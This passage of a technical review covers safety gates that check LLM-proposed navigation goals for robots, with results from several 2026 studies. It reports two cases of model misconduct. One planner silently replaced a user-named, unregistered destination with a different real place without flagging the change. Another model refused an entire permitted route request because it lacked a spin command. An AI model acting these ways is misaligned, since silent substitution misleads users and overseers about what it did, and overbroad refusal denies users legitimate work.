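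The choice of check for a fail-closed design depends on more than accuracy. A check before or during the search tests whether the question has an answer, but the coordinate produced afterwards can still be wrong. Only the late check tests the goal that the planner will receive. The prompted check in the middle position is also optional, so if the system never uses it, the coordinate goes out unchecked and the design is fail-open. A designer could combine an early check, which quickly rejects unanswerable requests, with a compulsory late one.

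### Three risk scores and a plain map lookup

In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026) tested a gate on a complete map of one small flat, which gives the robot an easier task than searching a video. Their test set, TRUST-NAV, has 206 instructions: 95 are valid, 41 are ambiguous ("Go to the chair"), 40 name something the flat doesn't have, such as a piano, and 30 wrongly combine things the flat does have, such as a refrigerator in a bedroom.

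A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the instruction and a summary of the map. It gives three scores from 0 to 1: *a* for ambiguity, *h* for things missing from the map, and *c* for conflicts with the map. The software combines them into an overall risk, R = 0.3a + 0.4h + 0.3c, and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. Reject if h is above 0.8 or c is above 0.85.
2. Ask for clarification if a is above 0.4.
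3. Execute if R is 0.3 or less.
4. Ask if R is 0.7 or less.
5. Otherwise, reject.

Rules 1 and 2 are needed because a weighted sum can hide one high score. If h is 0.9 and the other scores are zero, R is only 0.36. Without rule 1, the robot would then ask about a piano instead of saying that the flat has none.

The rules still let some doubtful instructions through to the planner. If h is 0.7 and the other scores are zero, R is 0.28 and the instruction passes, although the model has rated the object as probably missing. An instruction also passes if its conflict score is 0.85 and its other scores are zero. Rule 5 never applies with these settings, because any instruction that passes rules 1 and 2 has an R of at most 0.695. An operator who wanted a stricter gate would have to lower the limits in rules 1 and 3.

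The table gives the number of correct decisions to execute, ask or reject. The last two rows use the same language model and map lookup tools, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the gate's effect.

| System | Valid (95) | Ambiguous (41) | Not on the map (40) | Conflict (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the nearest matching object | 59 | 0 | 33 | 4 |
| Lookup that handles several steps | 90 | 0 | 31 | 4 |
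| Language model with the map in its prompt | 90 | 32 | 27 | 26 |
| Planner with map tools | 82 | 24 | 37 | 26 |
| Planner with map tools and the gate | 75 | 36 | 33 | 29 |

The gate raised the planner's correct decisions from 87 to 98 on the 111 risky instructions, but lowered them from 82 to 75 on the 95 valid ones. A wrong decision does not always mean a wrong trip, since a robot that asks about the piano is counted as wrong even though it stays where it is.

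The planner listed exactly the right destinations for 74 valid instructions on its own and for 57 with the gate, a drop of 17. Sobczak and colleagues attribute the drop to the gate's caution, but the gate blocked only 7 more valid instructions than the planner did alone, and it should not spoil the plans for instructions that it passes. The other 10 losses probably have another cause, such as variation between runs. If chance can change the results by that much, it could also account for much of the gain of 11.

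A plain map lookup, which needs no language model, caught 33 of the 40 missing objects, as many as the gate. It compares the words of the instruction with the types of object on the map, so "piano" matches nothing if the map has no piano. This version also failed on 36 valid instructions, but the version that handles several steps caught 31 missing objects and blocked only 5 valid instructions.

Neither lookup asked about any of the ambiguous instructions, because each takes the nearest match. They also accepted most of the conflicts, since the refrigerator and the bedroom are both on the map. The model-based scores are therefore more useful for these two problems than for missing objects. Lookups can also accept an instruction but choose the wrong place. The second program accepted 90 valid instructions but produced exactly the right destinations for only 29.

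### Setting the thresholds from stated costs

Sobczak and colleagues chose their weights and limits by trying them on a small set of examples. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the limits from the cost of each mistake, as in the threshold formula, with asking as a third option. CATWAY sorts instructions into four kinds and uses these costs:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
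| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An infeasible instruction needs an object, a place or an ability that the robot lacks. Suppose the only doubt is whether the requested printer exists, and let p be the probability that it does. The average penalty is 3(1 − p) for executing, 1 for asking and 4p for refusing, so the robot should execute if p is above 2/3, refuse if p is below 1/4 and ask in between. If the doubt is instead whether the user meant one of several printers, the average penalty is 5(1 − p) for executing and p for asking, so the robot should execute only if p is above 5/6.

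The penalties are Derner's own preferences. They penalize a trip to a nonexistent place less than refusing a clear instruction, which may suit a household robot but probably not one that carries blood samples. An operator can change the penalties without retraining anything. Derner tried ten other sets, but none raised the penalty for executing an ambiguous or infeasible instruction.

CATWAY estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted on 432 household instructions combines the votes and ratings. Derner then kept all the settings fixed and tested the gate on other household instructions, two new robot settings and TRUST-NAV. The tests used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The table gives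 the average cost per instruction.

| System | Model calls | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal prediction on ten votes | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Planner without a gate | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

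CATWAY cut the cost substantially compared with having no gate, but it also carried out fewer valid requests. On the household test, it executed 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% for a prompt that just asked for a decision. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model configurations. The simpler prompt executed an unsafe instruction in only one of 852 decisions, so most of CATWAY's advantage must come from ambiguous and infeasible instructions.

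Outside the household test, the advantage over cheaper methods was less clear. Conformal prediction did about as well, and stating the costs in the prompt was not significantly worse in four of the six configurations. An operator whose model reliably follows stated costs might reasonably choose the prompt method, which needs one call instead of eleven.

A simpler gate that used only the ten votes shows how a gate can do more harm than good. The software adds a small number v to the count for each of the four kinds so that ten identical votes aren't treated as certainty. If all ten votes are for "clear" and v is 0.5, the probability is 10.5/12, or 0.875, for "clear" and 0.042 for each of the others. With Derner's costs, the robot executes only if the probability of "clear" exceeds the sum of 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", 2 times that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe".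 That sum is 1.04, so the robot asks. If v is 0.4, the sum is 0.86 and the probability of "clear" is 0.90, so the robot executes.

For two of the six configurations, fitting on the household data put v just above the critical value of 0.417. Their vote-only gates therefore never executed a clear instruction on any test. On TRUST-NAV, these gates had a loss of 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.28 and 0.18 for the same models without a gate. Most of that sum comes from the possibility of an unsafe instruction, and TRUST-NAV doesn't contain any. An operator could detect this failure quickly by watching how often users confirm a request without changing it.

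### Recognising that something is absent

To refuse correctly, a robot may need evidence that it has looked properly and found nothing. *SafeVantage* (Lewis, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that answers yes, no or abstain when asked whether a home contains a type of object, such as a paper towel. It records the viewpoints each sighting came from and, separately, how much of the home it has seen.

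The robot answers yes only if the estimated probability is high and two sightings from different positions place the object in roughly the same spot. It answers no if the probability is low, and otherwise abstains. The penalty is 5 for a wrong yes, 2 for a wrong no and 0.5 for an abstention, plus a small penalty for distance travelled. A robot that always abstained would therefore have a penalty of 0.5.

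In 232 simulated houses, with eight moves allowed per question, SafeVantage had an average cost of 0.384 and answered 58% of the questions. The main comparison method, which looked first in rooms where objects like the target are common, had a cost of 0.396 but answered only 38%. The costs are almost the same, but a user would find SafeVantage much more helpful, so a safety figure should be reported with the answer rate. Both robots could abstain, so the experiment compares ways of gathering evidence and does not test the effect of adding a gate.

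Lewis and colleagues also gave four systems the same 160 images from each of 36 scanned homes. The scoring penalty includes 0.001 for each image, and a system that always abstained would have a penalty of 0.66. SafeVantage answered 44% of the questions and had a penalty of 0.524. A system that searched written captions of the images answered 57%, but its penalty was 0.715, higher than if it had never answered. It answered yes for 24% of the absent objects, compared with 6% for SafeVantage.

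The record of what the robot has seen matters most for deciding that an object is absent. In a separate test on 12 scanned indoor scenes, a rule that used this record recognised 98% of the cases in which the robot had looked and the object was absent, while a rule that used only detection scores recognised 5%. A low score can mean that the object is absent or that the camera never pointed at its location, and only the record can distinguish these cases.

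SafeVantage judges whether a type of object is present somewhere, so a robot could still drive to the wrong printer after a correct yes for "printer". If somebody moved the printer after the search, SafeVantage's separate sightings would all give the old position.

### Wrong goals that pass every check

A gate that checks only the form of a goal has a different weakness. In *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns an operator's instruction into a structured policy that lists destinations, stops, closed zones and time limits. The model must choose from places already registered on the map. A fixed validator program then checks that the names exist, the values are in range and the parts don't contradict each other, and it rejects the whole policy if any check fails. Chae and colleagues tested this on 150 commands, all of which had a correct policy.

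| Model | Correct policies accepted | Wrong policies accepted | Wrong share of accepted | No policy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 15.7% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 7.6% | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 4.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 2.1% | 5 |

The validator itself seems to have blocked no correct policies, but it was less useful with better models. It caught 23 of the 43 wrong policies from Llama 3.1-8B and 15 of 25 from Qwen2.5-7B, but only 1 of 8 from Qwen3-8B and 1 of 4 from Qwen3.5-9B, though the last two counts are very small. This is probably because better models make fewer errors of form, so their remaining errors look like valid policies.

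Those errors included missing closed zones, skipped stops and added destinations. An added destination passes a map lookup because it is a real place, even though the operator never requested it. The rates in the table cover every kind of error, so they do not measure how often the robot would make a wrong trip. They may also be too low for other sites, since the researchers wrote both the commands and the model's instructions.

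A language model can remove the contradiction from a command before the validator checks it. Llama 3.1-8B was given 100 contradictory commands, such as one that both closes a zone and sends the robot through it. It recognised only 45 as contradictory, though the system as a whole blocked 96. Some of the others got through because the model had dropped one of the conflicting parts, and the validator, which checks the policy without the original command, found no conflict. Chae and colleagues suggest showing the operator the instruction next to the proposed policy, so that someone who knows what was meant can compare the two.

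### The comparison missing from these studies

These five studies compare different gates, different thresholds, or using a gate with using none. None of them keeps the gate the same and changes only what happens when it reaches no verdict, so their results show how good a gate's verdicts are, but not whether failing open or failing closed is better in that case.

Chae and colleagues introduced 37 faults, including failed connections to the language model, unreadable output and impossible values. Each time, the system rejected the new policy, kept the previous mission and sent no new goal to Nav2. This is good evidence that the software fails closed for these faults. But all the faults were in the proposed policy or the model that writes it, and the validator itself was always working. The experiment also had no fail-open version for comparison, so it doesn't show how many useful trips the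 rejections would have prevented.

Derner's gate always asks the user when it cannot form an estimate, and the study did not test the alternative. Derner came closest to testing this default by varying only v in the vote-only gate. The change switched the instructions with ten "clear" votes from execute to ask, all at once. For the four configurations that normally executed them, the switch raised the average cost on TRUST-NAV by about 0.35.

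For the version of Gemma without reasoning, the effect of asking depended on the setting. On the household test, 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong, and asking about all of them lowered the estimated cost slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. In the new settings, all 42 such votes were right, so every question was unnecessary. The theory predicts this pattern for no-verdict cases, where the better default depends on the ratio of right goals to wrong ones. But ten votes for "clear" are a strong verdict, so the result can't be applied to timeouts or missing images.

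A gate can also have a default that nobody chose. When Derner rebuilt the gate of Sobczak and colleagues, the software replaced any missing score with 0.5. Under the published rules, the gate then fails closed if the ambiguity score is missing, because 0.5 is above the limit of 0.4 and the robot asks. A missing score for *h* adds only 0.2 to the overall risk, so if the other scores are low, the gate fails open and lets the instruction through. Derner reports that the substitution changed no decisions in the tests, but it could on a robot with an unreliable connection.

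The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the fail-closed and fail-open designs differ only when the gate returns no verdict. An operator could run a fail-closed robot, record each goal it holds for lack of a verdict, note the cause, and have somebody check whether the goal was right. Cutting the gate's connection on a random tenth of requests would produce enough timeouts. The operator could then use the ratio of right to wrong goals for each cause to calculate which default does less harm, without the robot making any of the doubtful trips.

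## Trials on physical robots

The gates in the previous section mostly worked on written instructions, recorded video or simulated homes. Several studies from 2026 connected the proposed goal to a physical robot, although some of their main results still come from simulation.

### Twenty-eight sealed instructions

Abaza and colleagues ran their system on two wheeled robots on one floor of a university building in Bucharest, with a map of 24 nodes and 18 annotated objects. The software first checks whether an instruction rules out a place, such as "anywhere but the lab". If it does, the software sends it straight to the vision-language model with a list of forbidden nodes. Otherwise, it tries the fixed rules described earlier and stops at the first that gives a destination. It starts with destinations stored for similar earlier instructions, then tries node numbers, node names, object identifiers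 and attributes, and finally object classes.

If no rule gives a destination, the request goes to the model, a small version of Qwen3.5. The request also goes to the model if the chosen destination contradicts a room number in the instruction, unless the user gave a node number. The model returns a node number, or −1 to make the robot ask for clarification. The software then checks that the node exists and isn't forbidden before sending a goal to Nav2.

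To test the whole system, the first author wrote 28 instructions, listed the acceptable responses to each and sealed both before the first run. One physical robot received all 28 instructions, two of which were unclear enough that it should have asked a question.

| Outcome | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Acceptable destination | 17 |
| Wrong destination | 6 |
| Destination where the robot should have asked | 2 |
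| Unreadable reply from the model, so no destination | 3 |
| Question to the user | 0 |

The system therefore produced 25 destinations, of which eight were wrong. Nothing later in the motion path was likely to stop those eight, because the robots almost always reached the goals they were given. Over the whole campaign, they arrived in 162 of the 164 runs that sent a goal to Nav2. In one of the six wrong-destination cases, the robot failed to reach the wrong node, then tried again and reached it.

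One of the two unclear instructions was "Where is the H sign?", and the map had no such sign. The object-class rule sent the robot to node 23, probably because its camera had recorded a stop sign there and the rule accepts a partial match on "sign". The later checks accepted the goal because node 23 exists.

The list of acceptable destinations reflects one person's judgement, so a master's student at the same faculty also judged the instructions, without seeing the list or the results. Scored against his answers, the system got 16 right instead of 17.

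The robot stayed still after the three unreadable replies because of a formatting error. This looks cautious in a log, but no part of the software had judged the requests doubtful. The design did fail closed, because an unreadable reply produced no goal. However, all three requests had an acceptable destination, so these were in effect false refusals.

A routine software update could remove this kind of protection. Abaza and colleagues later replayed 68 recorded requests through the same model three times each. The software could not parse 23 of the 204 replies, but 14 of those 23 contained a usable node number. A more tolerant parser would have turned those 14 stops into trips, whether or not the destination was right.

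The robots could ask questions in other conditions. A separate set of runs used 14 instructions that ruled out a place, and with repeats this made 39 attempts. The system asked for clarification 22 times, chose a permitted place 13 times, failed with an error four times and never chose a forbidden place. The prompt for these requests explicitly warns about the exclusion, which may be why the model returned −1 so often here and never in the sealed test.

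### A margin that never came into play

The rule for reusing stored destinations includes the abstention margin described earlier, which requires a destination to lead its best rival by at least 0.10. In the trials, this rule chose a destination 39 times, each time with a perfect word overlap of 1.0, where 0.75 was required. The 39 requests used only five different wordings, and the best rival was always at least 0.80 behind. Any margin between 0 and 0.80 would have led to the same decisions, so the trials give no evidence that the margin prevents wrong trips.

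Abaza and colleagues then tested the rule without a robot, on 47 instructions written to be borderline cases. The rule matched 14 of the 23 instructions it should have matched, and 11 of the 24 it should not have. Most of the errors came from instructions that shared nearly all their words with a stored instruction but meant something else. Real users would probably give fewer instructions like these, but nearly identical wording is clearly weak evidence that two instructions refer to the same destination.

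The way the system fills this store adds another risk. It saves a destination for reuse if the same instruction has come up at least three times, at least 80% of the attempts gave the same node, and the model chose an accepted destination at least once. Nobody checks that the node is right, so the system can save a mistake that the model makes consistently, and the robot then repeats it without querying the model. With so few attempts, whether a destination meets the 80% threshold can also vary between runs. The system rejected one candidate in the trials, but accepted it in eight of nine replays with different models or random seeds.

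### The same prompt with and without enforcement

A model may propose invalid goals even when its prompt says which goals are invalid. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, separated the effect of giving the model this information from the effect of blocking the robot. They ran their main test in simulation, where a drone searches for an injured person and a wheeled rover drives to the position the drone reports.

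A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, writes the plan. As with the handles in Vu and colleagues' system, the plan can name the destination ("victim") and leave the software to fill in the position. Just before each step, a separate program with fixed rules checks five things:

1. The robot has the requested skill.
2. The destination is valid and is the one the user named.
3. The step comes next in the permitted order.
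4. The robot is available and ready.
5. Any value that depends on an earlier step, such as the person's position, has arrived.

Two of the test conditions gave the model the same prompt, including all the rules, but the program could block a step in one, while every step went to the robots in the other. Each condition covered 20 missions, eight of which contained a deliberate fault. A robot was unavailable in four of these, the destination was outside the permitted area in two, and the drone reported no usable position in two.

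Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison for a humanoid and a four-legged robot, using the real checking software but mock-ups in place of the robots. A false dispatch is an invalid step sent to a robot. Values in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | False dispatches, prompt only | False dispatches, with enforcement | Fault missions blocked, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone and rover | 23% (14–37%) | 0% (0–8%) | 8 of 8 (68–100%) |
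| Mock-ups of two legged robots | 26% (14–42%) | 0% (0–10%) | 8 of 8 (68–100%) |

Without enforcement, all eight faulty steps in the simulation were sent, and six of them moved a robot. The other two caused no movement only because the navigation software rejected their malformed goals. One rover kept driving towards a point outside the permitted area until the mission's five-minute limit.

The model's plans vary from run to run, so Liu and colleagues also tested one fixed set of plans with and without enforcement. False dispatches fell from 9 of 35 steps to none with enforcement, so better planning can't explain the drop. Enforcement blocked no valid missions in the simulation and added less than a second to the average planning time.

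The intervals are wide because there were few faults. The program blocked eight out of eight, but it might still miss almost a third of similar faults. The researchers also injected only faults that the program's rules cover, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the rules work as written. For example, the program would not catch a registered destination that had moved since the last survey.

One example from the mock-up test is closer to the problem of an uncertain destination. The user asked the robot to carry a red cube to the "rooftop helipad", which wasn't a registered place. Without a list of skills and places, the model invented a skill that the robot lacked, an error that is easy to detect. With the full list and rules, it changed the destination, without flagging the change, to "dropoff", a real place that the user had not mentioned. This goal would pass a check that the place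 exists, but the program rejected it because one of its rules forbids replacing a destination that the user named. Giving a model more information about the map can therefore make its mistakes harder to catch, although Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

Only two runs used physical robots. In both, a person asked for the red cube. The humanoid handed it over when the person stood nearby, and loaded it onto the four-legged robot when the person was across the room. Neither run contained a fault, so the enforcement has yet to stop a physical robot in a published trial. Liu and colleagues make no statistical claims from these runs.

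### Driving to a place to find out

Between refusing a goal and accepting it, a robot can travel to the place and look. Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenBelief-Nav*, describe a procedure for this:

1. Pick the mapped object that best matches the request and drive to it.
2. Check that enough of the stored object should be visible from where the robot stands. If not, move once and look again.
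3. Check that something in view matches the words of the request.
4. Check that this thing overlaps the object's stored position.
5. If all three checks succeed, confirm the target. Otherwise, exclude this object for the current request and try the next best match.
6. Give up after two objects.

An arrival that the robot cannot confirm counts as a failure, so the arrival check itself fails closed.

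Nguyen and colleagues tested the procedure on a Unitree G1 humanoid in ten situations, running each once with the full procedure and once with only the first choice. In five situations the first choice was right, and both versions confirmed the target every time. In the other five, where a similar object could be mistaken for the target, the first choice alone succeeded once and the full procedure three times, for totals of 6 and 8 out of 10.

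The procedure made 14 visits in ten runs, so the two extra successes took four extra visits. Six of the 14 visits ended without confirmation. A gain of two successes in ten runs could easily be chance. The target was on the map in every run. If it had been missing, the robot would have visited two wrong objects before giving up. All the paper's other navigation results come from simulation.

The value of such a trip depends on whether the robot recognises the target when it arrives. In trials by Abaza and colleagues, robots drove to the mapped position of a fire extinguisher eight times. The extinguisher was there for four of the trips and had been removed for the other four, and the arrival check was right every time.

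In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) found that recognition was much less reliable. They used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to check camera images from a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot for four targets.

| Target | Images in which a person could see it | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue office chair | 15 | 10 |
| Red stool | 16 | 10 |
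| Orange traffic cone | 16 | 0 |
| Person | 16 | 1 |

The model never reported a target in the 193 images without one, so a sighting was good evidence that the target was there. But it missed the target 21 times, so a failure to see it was often poor evidence that it was absent. Asking for broader categories recovered 11 of those misses, but the model then accepted the wrong chair in one image.

Looking again from the same viewpoint helped little. Spot left and returned to eight viewpoints six times each, and 36 of the 40 repeat looks gave the same result as the look before. At all three of the chair's viewpoints, the model missed the chair on all six visits. Shrote and colleagues then removed the objects and repeated the visits. The model again reported no chair on every visit to these viewpoints, so its answers could not show whether the chair had been removed.

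### Withdrawing a remembered place

Shrote and colleagues have the robot stop relying on a doubtful memory without concluding that the object is gone. Each confirmed memory starts as active, and the robot may drive straight to the remembered place. After one failed check there, the memory becomes suspect and the robot no longer uses it as a destination. After a second failure from a viewpoint at least half a metre or 20 degrees away from the first, it becomes dormant. The robot keeps the memory, and a fresh sighting makes it active again.

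The second stage does not change where the robot goes, because the robot already avoids suspect memories, and one miss is enough to withdraw a place as a destination. This works when somebody has taken a stool away, but the model missed the blue chair in two-thirds of the images that showed it, so the robot would often give up on a chair that was still there. In the repeated visits, a rule that discarded a memory after one miss would have kept only three of the eight valid memories, and a rule that waited for six misses would have kept five.

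To test whether the rule changes behaviour, Shrote and colleagues removed the red stool, had Spot search for it once without success, and then asked Spot to find it again from three starting points. A version that kept no record of the failed visit chose the old location all three times, while the version with the new rule chose an unexplored area each time. All three starts shared the same failed visit, so they amount to a single test case.

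These runs ended as soon as the robot had chosen its next goal, so the comparison counted choices of destination rather than completed wrong trips. It also doesn't show whether the new rule shortens a search. In one further run, with the stool back in place, the robot set out for the remembered position, recognised the stool on the way and ended the search early. On long drives elsewhere in the study, an operator steered Spot.

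Under this rule, when the robot stops relying on its memory, it explores instead of refusing the task, so the user sees it keep moving but gets no explanation.

### When a trip is cheap enough to count as a test

The threshold formula can show when going to look is worthwhile. Let T be the cost of a wasted journey, in which the robot finds the wrong place, recognises this and leaves without doing anything there. If the arrival check is perfect, T replaces W, the cost of a wrong trip, and the robot should go when

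p > T / (T + R),

where p is again the probability that the goal is right and R the cost of a false refusal. With W = 20R, the threshold without an arrival check was 0.95. With a perfect check, and a wasted journey only as bad as a false refusal, it falls to 0.50.

An unreliable check removes most of this advantage. Suppose the robot misses the right target a third of the time, as Spot did overall, and confirms 5% of wrong places. The expected loss from a wrong goal is then T + 0.05W, or 2R. With a right goal, the loss is 2R a third of the time, because the robot wastes the journey and also fails the user. The threshold rises to about 0.86.

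T is low only if arriving is harmless. A parcel robot can keep its compartment locked until the check succeeds, so a wasted journey uses some time and battery charge. A robot guiding a visitor also makes the visitor walk to the wrong room. On an isolation ward, entering is itself harmful, so T is nearly as large as W and the trip can't serve as a test. A designer could account for this in a fail-closed gate by having it issue separate permits for inspecting a location and for delivering there, and refuse inspection permits for sensitive areas.

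When the robot is unsure which of two printers the user means, asking is usually quicker than travelling to check. A trip is more useful when somebody may have moved the printer. If the map has no printer, the robot has no position to check and would have to search.

A robot can sometimes settle a doubt by moving only far enough to get a clear view. *CLOSER* (2026) describes a check that answers yes, no or uncertain, and moves the robot closer when the answer is uncertain. In one simulated search for a sofa, the robot approached a doubtful object, recognised it as a bed and continued searching. The same software ran on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in two real rooms where stacked blocks hid the target at first, and it reached a decision once the robot had moved round them. These demonstrations did not include a success rate.

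### How much the hardware runs can support

The main results and the physical runs often come from different parts of the same study:

| Study | On physical robots | In simulation, on mock-ups or on recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Abaza and colleagues | 28 sealed instructions on one robot; 199 valid runs in all on two robots | Replays through other models; 47 near-match instructions |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 demonstrations without faults | All comparisons with and without enforcement |
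| Shrote and colleagues | Camera tests, repeated visits, 3 pairs of goal choices and 1 search | Other ways of updating the memory |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 20 runs in 10 situations | 78 navigation trials for each method |
| *CLOSER* | Demonstrations in 2 rooms | Main results |

*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) shows that larger physical trials are possible, reporting 300 valid runs. Three systems attempted the same 20 instructions, with 100 runs per system. The best system succeeded in 60% of runs and the others in 53% and 49%. A run counted as a failure if a safety operator had to take over. Even with 100 runs per system, the gap between 60% and 53% could be due to chance. Every instruction also had a surveyed target, so the trial measured how well the systems reach a place that exists.

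Most of these studies included too few runs to support a safety claim about wrong trips. If a robot makes no wrong trips in 20 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent runs without a wrong trip. Repeating a few instructions many times doesn't produce independent runs, because a robot that handles a request correctly once will often do so every time.

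The developers of each system also designed and ran its tests. Abaza and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by sealing their instructions and bringing in a second judge, but he came from the same faculty and the robots stayed on one floor. Shrote and colleagues worked in a single indoor space. A map with few similar objects, or a floor that the developers know well, can make a system look more reliable than it would be elsewhere.

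No trial compared fail-open and fail-closed versions of the same robot on real trips. The trials included a few missing targets (the H sign, the extinguisher and the stool), but the robots drove to a mapped position or went exploring. None declined the trip and offered the user a choice of verified places.

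## Studies of users and of the cost of asking

The user loses a trip when the robot wrongly refuses to go, and spends time and attention when it asks a question. Studies with people give some idea of these losses, but most measure how satisfied users are with a robot that goes to the right place, or how well a robot does when an ideal user answers its questions.

### A guide dog that offers known places

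A wrong trip is worse for someone who cannot see where the robot has stopped. *From Woofs to Words* (Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue system for a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, that guides blind people indoors. A language model receives a list of eight places, such as the kitchen and the conference room, and may reply only with a question or a command to go to one of them. It is prompted to suggest every place that fits an ambiguous request, and to say so if the requested place is not on the list.

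A separate program checks each reply. If the reply has the wrong format or names no valid place, the robot instead says it can only help with nearby places it knows, and asks whether the user would like to go somewhere nearby. The design therefore fails closed on such a reply, although the robot's message names no alternatives. The check only looks for keywords, so it would accept a reply that sends someone to the kitchen after they asked for the pharmacy.

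Before the robot sets off, the software plans a route to each suitable place and the model describes the choices. For example, the kitchen might be three minutes away through one door, and the water fountain one minute away with no doors. The user then chooses. On the way, the robot announces the areas it enters and its arrival, which helps a blind user follow the route. However, the announcements rely partly on the same map as the goal, so if a room is mislabeled, the robot will go to the wrong room and announce the name the user was expecting.

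Hayamizu and colleagues list seven legally blind participants aged 40 to 68, two of whom had used guide dogs. They excluded one person who did not meet the vision requirement, and the average ratings fit six people. Each participant asked for a conference room and walked there under three conditions, while an operator steered the robot for safety. Participants then rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5:

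| Statement | Little speech on the way | Surroundings described | Surroundings and route choices described |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language interface is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot is more helpful than other aids | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I can easily communicate with the robot | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| I prefer a guide dog to the robot | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

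With six raters, one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.17, so the drop in perceived safety means very little. A higher score for the statement in the last row favours the dog, but Hayamizu and colleagues read that row as a preference for the robot. Some participants may have misread the statement too.

Everyone asked for a place on the robot's list, so the safeguard was never needed. The ratings suggest that blind users value having more information about a trip, but do not show how they would respond to a refusal.

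A simulation that used GPT-4 as the user covered more requests. The 77 requests came from 16 students who imagined being visually impaired. The system chose a suitable place in 94.8% of cases. Every requested place was again on the list.

Three further simulated tasks show how talking can save time. When the robot described the routes, the average conversation grew from 85 to 116 words, but the walk shortened from 73 to 55 metres because the simulated user chose closer places. Hayamizu and colleagues assumed a speaking rate of 2.5 words per second and a walking speed of 0.3 metres per second. At those rates, the extra talk took 12 seconds and the shorter walk saved 59.

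The same rates give a rough estimate of when asking saves time. Suppose a wrong room is 30 metres away, so that going there and back wastes 200 seconds, and a 50-word exchange takes 20 seconds. If only time matters and the answer always settles the destination, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the wasted trip takes only 60 seconds, and the robot should ask only when it is less than 67% sure. A faster robot should therefore ask less often, unless a wrong trip does other harm, such as leaving a blind person in an unfamiliar room.

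### Refusing a route and refusing a place

Users also spend effort after a refusal when they have to work out a better instruction. In *Navigating Task Complexity*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Dicke (2026) studied 226 engineering students who were new to directing robots through a language model. They wrote instructions for a simulated robot on a 13-by-7 grid with obstacles. Many worked in pairs or threes, so the first task produced 123 instructions for each of two models.

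That task was to visit three checkpoints without hitting an obstacle or moving diagonally. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered without a reasoning step, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned first. Dicke's prompt told both models to return a failure message with a reason if a request was irrelevant or impossible. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro went on to the harder tasks.

| Model and task | Successful plan | Refusal | Faulty plan |
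|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, three checkpoints in any order | 22.0% | 4.1% | 73.9% |
| 2.5 Pro, the same task | 51.5% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| 2.5 Pro, fixed order, no square visited twice | 33.7% | 5.1% | 61.2% |
| 2.5 Pro, the same rules with a fourth checkpoint | 22.0% | 15.9% | 62.1% |

Dicke concludes that the non-reasoning model, Flash-Lite, kept planning routes to the goal, while the reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to refuse when it could not plan safely. The evidence for the first claim is good, since 61.0% of Flash-Lite's plans hit an obstacle, compared with 31.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The evidence for the second is much weaker, because the models' refusal rates differed by only one percentage point on the one task that both attempted. Even on the hardest task, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a faulty plan about four times as often as it refused.

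The students also wrote separate instructions for the two models. They spelled out a route in 42 of the 123 instructions for Flash-Lite and in 27 of those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, in which more reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini less likely to decline a request for a missing object, but the tasks differ. Dicke's models had the exact position of every checkpoint and only had to find a permitted route. A model can check a route square by square, and if it finds no permitted route, it has a reason to stop. In the *Yes-Man Syndrome* benchmark, the object was absent from the photograph, and a model cannot get new observations by reasoning longer.

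The prompts also differed, since only Dicke's offered a way to refuse. Dicke compared two models, whereas the benchmark varied the amount of reasoning in a single model. The benchmark is the closer match for a robot with an uncertain destination. An ordinary path planner can also catch obstacle collisions, whichever model writes the plan.

In one of Dicke's examples, a student asked the robot to visit all the checkpoints in order and then spin once. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the whole request because the robot had no spin command. A user would probably have preferred an offer to make the visits without the spin.

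On the hardest task, instructions that listed points along the route succeeded about 35% of the time, compared with about 15% for those that stated only the goal. Only 15 instructions listed route points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Dicke's students got better results by doing some of the planning themselves, and a success rate does not measure that extra work. They had also seen worked examples and received advice between tasks. Hospital visitors would have neither, but they could rephrase a refused request, which the students could not.

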